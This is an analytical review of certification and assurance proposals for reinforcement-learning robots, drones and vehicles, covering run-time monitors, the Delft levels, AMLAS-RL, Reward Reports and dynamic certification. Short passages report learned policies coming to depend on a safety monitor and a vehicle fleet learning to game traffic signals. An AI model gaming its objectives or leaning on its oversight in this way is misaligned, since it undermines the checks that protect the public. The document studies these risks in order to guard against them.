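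In its roadmap, the FAA lists run-time assurance as a research subject and asks how to know that the monitor's model is correct and how much confidence to place in the fallback. It also asks why a fallback that guarantees safety should be only the backup. For the drone, hovering is only the backup because it is safe but doesn't get the inspection done. When the fallback could do the whole job acceptably, the developer has a weak case for adding a learned policy.

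### Learning behind a monitor

The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, so it could in principle still hold while the policy learns in service. European machinery law already allows something similar for a warehouse robot whose conventional safety functions control every hazard the policy could create. The FAA has suggested run-time assurance only for learned AI, which doesn't change in operation. But it also says that safety assurance for a system that learns in operation must be built into the operating environment or the learning process, and a monitor would be a reasonable way to start doing that.

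However, a real monitor sometimes fails, and a changing policy may need it more often. If the policy in the example drifted from one dangerous situation in every 1,000 hours to one in every 10 hours, the accident rate would rise a hundredfold even with the same monitor. Training can encourage this reliance on the monitor, as it did with the policies that came to depend on Yang and colleagues' filter.

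An approval could deal with part of this by limiting how often the monitor may intervene. Suppose each drone flies 10 hours a day and the approval assumes one intervention per 1,000 hours. Each drone would then have about a 1 in 430 chance of two or more interventions in a given week. A fixed program could treat a second intervention within a week as a sign of drift and restore the last tested parameters. In a fleet of 100 drones, this would cause roughly one false alarm a month, which seems tolerable.

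Learning would also have to leave the monitor, the fallback and their sensors unchanged. Even then, the guarantee covers only the hazards in the monitor's model. If the monitor only measures distance to obstacles, a drone could avoid every wall and still learn to fly low over a playground because the route is shorter. In-service learning behind a monitor is therefore most plausible where the hazards are few and easy to measure and a reliable fallback exists.

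### When stopping is not safe

A wheeled warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for help. The inspection drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback might be to climb to a safe height and circle. Circling is safe only while the airspace is clear and the fuel lasts, and the aircraft still has to land. A legged robot that relies on its learned policy to keep its balance has a similar difficulty.

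Cars can stop, but some places are dangerous to stop in. If a car stops in a motorway lane, a driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs about 120 metres to stop, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 56 km/h.

Pulling over would be safer, but the fallback then has to find the hard shoulder, judge gaps in traffic and predict whether other drivers will give way. It may need neural networks to do this, and it becomes nearly as hard to verify as the policy it backs up. One compromise is to restrict the car to roads where a simple fallback is enough, such as slow roads with good visibility. Another is for the monitor to keep an escape route open throughout the trip, such as an empty space beside the car, and switch to the fallback before that route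 closes. In dense traffic this would often make the car slow down or stay stopped.

### The Delft framework

In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (2024), Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology propose certification requirements specifically for RL in air transport. They assign each application a level based on how much harm it could do and how much authority it has. An applicant must meet the requirements for the application's level and all lower ones, and should choose the stricter level when in doubt.

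| Level | Worst foreseeable result | Evidence about the algorithm | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Reduced safety margins that a person can cover | Examples of success in expected cases | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Discomfort or injuries to a few people | Examples that fairly represent the expected range | Extensive robustness tests |
| B | Possible fatal injuries | Full analysis of states and actions, or use only in tested combinations | Retraining needs a new certification |
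| A | Many fatal injuries | As for B | Any change needs a new certification |

The applicant must also compare training conditions with real ones. At level A, the policy must have trained in a safe real environment or a highly faithful simulator, with real data from the aircraft or other machine it will control. Ribeiro and colleagues want evidence that the policy takes no prohibited actions and, at levels A and B, that it doesn't pass through a temporarily bad state to reach a better one. For example, an air traffic policy could not briefly direct two aircraft towards each other to shorten a queue later. Level A also requires safeguards that recognise undesirable actions and untested situations, which are in effect a monitor.

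The evidence about the algorithm is easier to provide for tables than for neural networks. Engineers can inspect every state and action in a small table, so a policy like that of ACAS X fits the framework fairly well. Ribeiro and colleagues would limit neural networks at levels A and B to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has tested. Taken literally, this rule excludes most neural networks. A network with 10 inputs that can each take 100 values has $10^{20}$ possible states, and testing a million a second would take about 3 million years. If the rule instead means staying within tested ranges, the applicant still has to argue that the network is safe in the untested states within those ranges.

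Under the update rules, a retrained model counts as a new model. Level B allows an exception for training that adds new situations, if the applicant shows that existing functions are unaffected. A developer could meet this condition most easily by leaving the old network unchanged, training a second one for the new situations, and using a fixed program to choose between them. At level A, even this would need a new certification, so in-service learning is practically impossible there, although Ribeiro and colleagues list the ability to adapt by training in the operational environment as one of RL's attractions.

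They call the framework initial rather than complete, and hope to develop it with regulators. They have not yet applied it to RL products in the final stage of development, which would show where applicants struggle to comply. The framework also lacks guidance on how to build a suitable simulator and which benchmarks to use. Without this guidance, two assessors could easily disagree about whether a simulator is a "fair representation" of the real environment.

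Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a circular problem. Researchers can't fully understand how simulation differs from operation until they deploy RL, but they can't deploy it until somebody certifies it. The FAA's plan to begin with less critical uses partly addresses this. Researchers could use a policy that only advises a controller to test how well the simulator predicts real traffic, without any aircraft depending on the policy's advice. They would learn less about what happens when the policy acts by itself, because the controller would reject some of its worst suggestions before anyone saw their effects.

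## Assurance proposals written for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro and colleagues set out what an applicant should show about an RL policy, but gave little guidance on how to produce the evidence. Three academic proposals cover parts of that task. AMLAS-RL is a procedure for building a safety case around an RL policy. In a Reward Report, developers record what they train a system to optimise and how that changes. Under dynamic certification, an authority would widen or narrow what a machine is allowed to do as evidence comes in. Researchers have tried these ideas on a simulated vehicle, a chatbot and a simple model of a drone, among other examples, but no authority appears to have adopted any of them.

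### From requirements to deployment in AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the six stages of AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, to RL. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes the original as a process, developed with industry, that produces a safety case for a learned component. At the end of each stage, the developer writes an argument and attaches the evidence for it. If the evidence falls short, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

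The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that might damage its cargo. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The simulator places everything at random for each mission.

In the scoping stage, the developer describes the vehicle and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the policy must meet. Imrie and colleagues chose these:

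- The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps.
- It collides with the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

The 20-step limit came from a structured hazard review. The collision limit protects the people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle, though the team doesn't explain why one collision in ten missions would be acceptable.

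Next, the developer translates these into requirements for the learned component, as SMIRK's developers did for their pedestrian detector. The requirements need little translation when a policy controls the whole vehicle, because the policy's behaviour is the vehicle's behaviour. The team still noted that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions can conflict with reaching the goal, so that the engineers who design the reward know which trade-offs to expect.

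AMLAS-RL departs furthest from the original in its third stage, the data stage. In supervised learning, a team can check a data set for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness before training starts. RL has no such data set, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to whatever produces the training situations, usually a simulator. The simulated sensor readings must resemble real ones (relevance), the physics must be right (accuracy), and the simulator must cover the operating environment (completeness). Training must also return the policy to important situations often enough (balance).

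Three plans then take the place of a data set. The training plan covers the simulator, the length of each episode and what to measure. The internal test plan covers the developers' own checks. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work, so they can't train the system to pass those particular tests. For the vehicle, the plans called for 500 training episodes and 1,000 random test missions by the developers. The verification team would then run 500 random missions, plus 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

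In the fourth stage, the developers design the reward, then train and test the policy. In the fifth, the verification team carries out its own plan. In the last stage, the developers try the policy in the complete system and log erroneous behaviour. For RL, the log has to cover whole sequences of actions, because the decision that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier.

### How the simulated vehicle performed

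The policy received readings from 48 simulated range sensors and set the speed of each wheel. Its reward was

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The cost $c_t$ is 0.1 in an unsafe zone, 10 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Over a mission of $T$ steps, the progress terms sum to $\beta(D_0 - D_T)$, which depends only on where the vehicle starts and finishes. Apart from any discounting, arriving sooner therefore adds no reward, and a vehicle that stops just short of the goal gets almost the full amount. The reward barely reflects the requirement to arrive before the energy runs out.

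| Measure | Limit | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collides with obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' test but missed two of the limits when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans, and the vehicle never reached the deployment stage. This is modest evidence for using a separate verification team, whose 250 targeted missions exposed a weakness that the developers' 1,000 random missions had not.

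The success rates are less conclusive than the table suggests. After 1,000 missions, an observed rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, so the pass may have been luck. The failure at 57.6 per cent, from only 250 missions, may have been bad luck. If the policy kept succeeding in 60.8 per cent of missions, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was above 60 per cent would take about 10,000 missions, which a simulator can easily provide.

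The unsafe-zone limit appears to apply to every mission, but the team compared it with an average across missions. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on four missions out of five and 60 on the fifth, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would break the limit.

About 32 per cent of the developers' test missions must have run out of energy, since a mission could end only at the goal, in a collision or with an empty supply. The successful missions took only 89 steps on average, out of a possible 250, so the vehicle probably got stuck on the missions that ran out of energy rather than being slightly too slow. That would fit a reward that gives so little for the last stretch.

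The model-checking figures come from 5,000 further missions, which the verification team turned into a simplified probability model. They analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely such a model is to satisfy a formula. The published definitions make state 2 a collision and state 3 arrival, but the formulas require state 2 at least 60 per cent of the time and state 3 at most 10 per cent. Taken literally, this means a vehicle that crashed on most missions could pass. The results look sensible, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up, but an assessor relying on the formal check would have to read the formulas as well as the result.

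### What AMLAS-RL leaves undone

Imrie and colleagues treat the simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle's world, which is fair only because the vehicle is itself simulated. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot that trains in simulation first. In their survey of related work, they report that another group has already applied three stages of the original AMLAS to an existing RL component on a small physical car.

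The original AMLAS has informed industry guidance in defence, healthcare and car-making, but Hawkins and colleagues offer it "as guidance only". No regulator or standards body appears to have endorsed AMLAS-RL, though a developer could use it to produce evidence for a UL 4600 safety case.

The procedure also doesn't specify how much of the work to repeat after routine retraining. The verification plan would be less independent the second time, because the developers would probably have trained the vehicle near the obstacle by then.

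### What a Reward Report contains

An outsider can find the weakness in the simulated vehicle's reward because the team published the formula, but companies such as Waymo do not publish theirs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers document the objective, the reasons for it and every later revision.

Many developers publish model cards, which describe a trained model's intended use and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card for each version would not be enough. A model card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would show they were wrong.

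"Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports" distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the system's reaction to what it observes, such as a delivery robot braking for a pedestrian. Behaviour feedback changes the policy, as when engineers retrain the robot on its near misses. Exogenous feedback occurs when the world changes in response to the system, for example if older people start avoiding a street because of the robots. A model with frozen parameters can also cause exogenous feedback, so its Reward Report still needs to be kept up to date.

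A Reward Report has six sections. The entries below are invented, for a delivery robot.

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The operator, a contact, and the dates when this reward is in use |
| Optimisation intent | Reward for progress, penalty for collisions; minutes spent blocking kerb ramps measured but not rewarded |
| Institutional interface | The city and disability groups affected, and how a resident can contest the robot's behaviour |
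| Implementation | How engineers chose the size of the collision penalty, which simulator they used, and how often they retrain |
| Evaluation | Results in simulation and on the street, with any unexpected behaviour |
| System maintenance | Date of the next review, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes |

The blocked ramps are an example of an oversight metric, a measurement that matters to the public but is not part of the reward. The developer has to explain why the metric is left out of the reward and why somebody should monitor it. Keeping it out of training also makes it harder to game, as with safety performance indicators.

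An update trigger could be a metric crossing a safety threshold, or a demand from a group with the power to require an audit. The change log records what the developers changed, why, and what they learned from the deployed system. NHTSA could have used such a log as the starting point for its school-bus inquiry.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. Meta's designers helped with the BlenderBot report. The samples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems. They are not evidence that a report has prevented harm, and none covers a robot or car in commercial service.

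### What a regulator could do with the reports

The accompanying policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), matches each kind of feedback to a branch of American law. The link to liability is the most relevant to robots and vehicles. To prove negligence, an injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is hard when nobody can explain why a learned policy acted as it did. A report written before deployment would show which risks the designers knew about and which alternative rewards they rejected.

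One example in the proposal is a fleet of automated vehicles that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood and disrupts other road users. The designers may be at fault if they failed to document the behaviour. More of the blame could fall on the city's planners if the report described the behaviour and they allowed the fleet anyway, or on the fleet's managers if they hid the report.

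Competition law becomes relevant when a company wants to optimise traffic across a whole city. A regulator could treat the company's fleet as a common carrier required to offer fair access, and a third party could set or oversee the fleet's performance targets. Administrative law would apply if a company's system took over part of a public agency's job, such as controlling traffic lights. The reports would then show which decisions the agency had handed over.

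Liability also gives companies a reason to write as little as possible. If describing a risk helps to prove negligence later, a company's lawyers may prefer a vague report, particularly when the risk is serious. Voluntary reports would therefore be least reliable on the serious risks that regulators most need to know about. Making reports compulsory and penalising omissions would help, although a regulator would still struggle to prove what the designers knew.

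Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could refer to the reports in its AI risk management framework. They also propose that, in the long run, authorities certify RL systems for particular domains and certify the designers much as they do civil engineers.

Even a complete and honest report would be a poor guide to behaviour. Nobody could have predicted from their rewards how differently Siebinga and Abbink's two robots would behave. Gilbert and colleagues accept that small changes in implementation can alter behaviour substantially, and they use their template to ask for any engineering tricks that had a surprisingly strong effect.

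### Permission that grows and shrinks

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a single yes-or-no approval with a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context. A drone might start with daytime flights in rural areas. If it performed well, the authority could also permit flights at night or in more populated areas, and could withdraw a permission if performance declined or a new risk appeared.

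Testing has three stages, and a developer can return to an earlier one. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory and in models, while changes are still cheap. In transitional testing, the developer runs the real machine under close control and puts it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing checks, through supervised use in the permitted contexts, whether the machine is reliable and does what its users want.

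Their worked example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. The drone loses its radio connection with probability $p_1$ and must then land where it is. It regains the connection with probability $p_2$. The hazard is landing on the robot. A program calculates

$$p_{\max}\left[\neg\,\text{Crash}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{Goal}\right]$$

which is the highest probability, under the best available policy, that the drone reaches its goal without a crash on the way. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal, the answer is at least about 93 per cent. A failure rate of up to 7 per cent would be far too high for real flights, but the example is there to illustrate the method.

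The designers might then permit flights only where $p_1$ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, while a city with concrete buildings might need extra signal towers or a drone with a better radio. If the city has flat roofs where the drone can land safely, the team's model gives a policy that succeeds whatever the two probabilities are. The drone crosses between roofs only when it is safe. It may have to wait a very long time, so the designers might need to add battery charge to the model.

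The main advantage of this method is that $p_1$ is easy to measure. If the drone lost its connection in 20 of 200 independent checks, the operator could claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p_1$ was below about 0.14. To show directly that fewer than one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash, the operator would need about 30,000 flights without a crash. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the model is correct about what causes crashes.

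Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, apply the idea to a delivery robot in a city. A formal model first exposes conflicts between requirements, such as the conflict between being fast and not speeding through crowds. The robot's makers then train and test it in simulation, move it to a secluded part of the city, and finally run it on ordinary streets under close monitoring. The researchers expect the robot to keep changing as its makers learn more about its performance.

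The difficult decision is when to allow the robots into a new context. A hundred robots that each make ten trips a day would complete 30,000 trips in a month, enough to support a claim of fewer than one injury per 10,000 trips. If all those trips were on quiet pavements, they would provide little evidence about safety on busy ones, so the case for permission to use busy pavements would depend mostly on staged tests with crowds. Retraining halfway through the month would also split the trips between two policies.

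*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that after a change, a developer only needs to document and test the changed parameters and run regression tests on the rest. This works well if the drone gets a new radio, because the developer can measure $p_1$ again and leave the rest of the model unchanged. It helps much less after retraining, when the developer would have to test nearly everything again.

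Bakirtzis and colleagues call staged drug approval an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, though they accept that regulators couldn't use the same procedures for software. The comparison supports granting permission in stages better than continued learning, because a drug stays the same from one trial to the next.

The full method has not had a field trial. Some authorities already have powers that resemble part of it. For example, NHTSA can adjust its authorisations for Zoox, and Britain can vary or suspend an authorisation. Neither requires the formal models that Bakirtzis and colleagues consider essential.

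### Whether process and disclosure show safe behaviour

A developer could complete every stage of AMLAS-RL and publish a candid Reward Report, yet still release a dangerous robot. The proposals partly address this risk.

Imrie and colleagues say that verification must go beyond the reward and test the policy in potentially unsafe scenarios. Their example supports this, because the process stopped a vehicle that had passed its developers' tests. But the result depended on someone thinking to start the vehicle near the obstacle, and on limits that the team had largely chosen itself.

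Gilbert and colleagues say that a Reward Report would make it possible to review whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. They do not claim that the report proves this. Their position is reasonable, but somebody still has to carry out the review and test the policy, and the report doesn't determine which results are good enough.

Bakirtzis and colleagues largely agree with the objection. In the 2024 paper they call "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures, and warn that dynamic certification could itself become "a mere regulatory checklist" without better ways to measure uncertainty and relate models to reality. The 2022 paper responds to the complaint that a system such as a robot in a city is too complex for formal models. It argues that the model has to provide only part of the proof and can concentrate on behaviour that leads to losses, while physical tests cover more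 of the rest. Regulators could also simplify the environment or limit the machine's autonomy.

That answer is convincing for a known hazard, such as a drone landing on a robot, but weaker for one missing from the model, like the hazard behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Bakirtzis and colleagues reply that no certification process is perfect and that continued testing can reveal mistakes in the model. But when a hazard first appears on the street, the public is exposed to it before anybody corrects the model.

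### Safety arguments for a system that keeps learning

AMLAS-RL focuses on developing a policy before deployment. Researchers at York had worked on assured RL since at least 2017, when *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (Mason, Calinescu and Kudenko) appeared. One of their early proposals, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), dealt with learning that continues in service. Bragg and Habli argue that such a system is acceptably safe if, at all times, it is operating in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already in that state.

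For a delivery robot, a change would be safe if the update to its parameters introduced no new hazardous behaviour. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for this to later work. A predetermined change plan could supply some of that evidence if the robot tested each update before installing it.

They also warn that tight limits on learning can reduce safety, because a system that is never allowed to make mistakes may not discover the safest course of action. They suggest letting it make mistakes in simulation, but acknowledge that the real environment will differ. They also raise the more radical possibility that the system could update its own safety case as it learns, which they call highly contentious. If a robot learned from a faulty sensor that a crossing was empty, it might record that mistake as evidence of safety, so people would still need independent evidence.

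Robots already learn on real hardware in laboratories. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind on three kinds of physical robot. It found that some widely used default settings can be harmful, and identified others that make learning stable. Stable learning makes it more practical for robots to learn in service, but doesn't prevent them from learning dangerous behaviour.

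*Real-DRL* (Mao and Cai, 2025) deals with safety more directly. In this system, a four-legged robot learns while operating, and a separate "teacher" guides the learner and acts as a safety backup. Mao and Cai tested the system on a real robot and claim that it assures safety. The system would be a good test case for Bragg and Habli's argument. The teacher might provide evidence that the robot can reach a safe state when something goes wrong, but the developer would still have to show that each change to the learner introduces no hazard the teacher can't handle.
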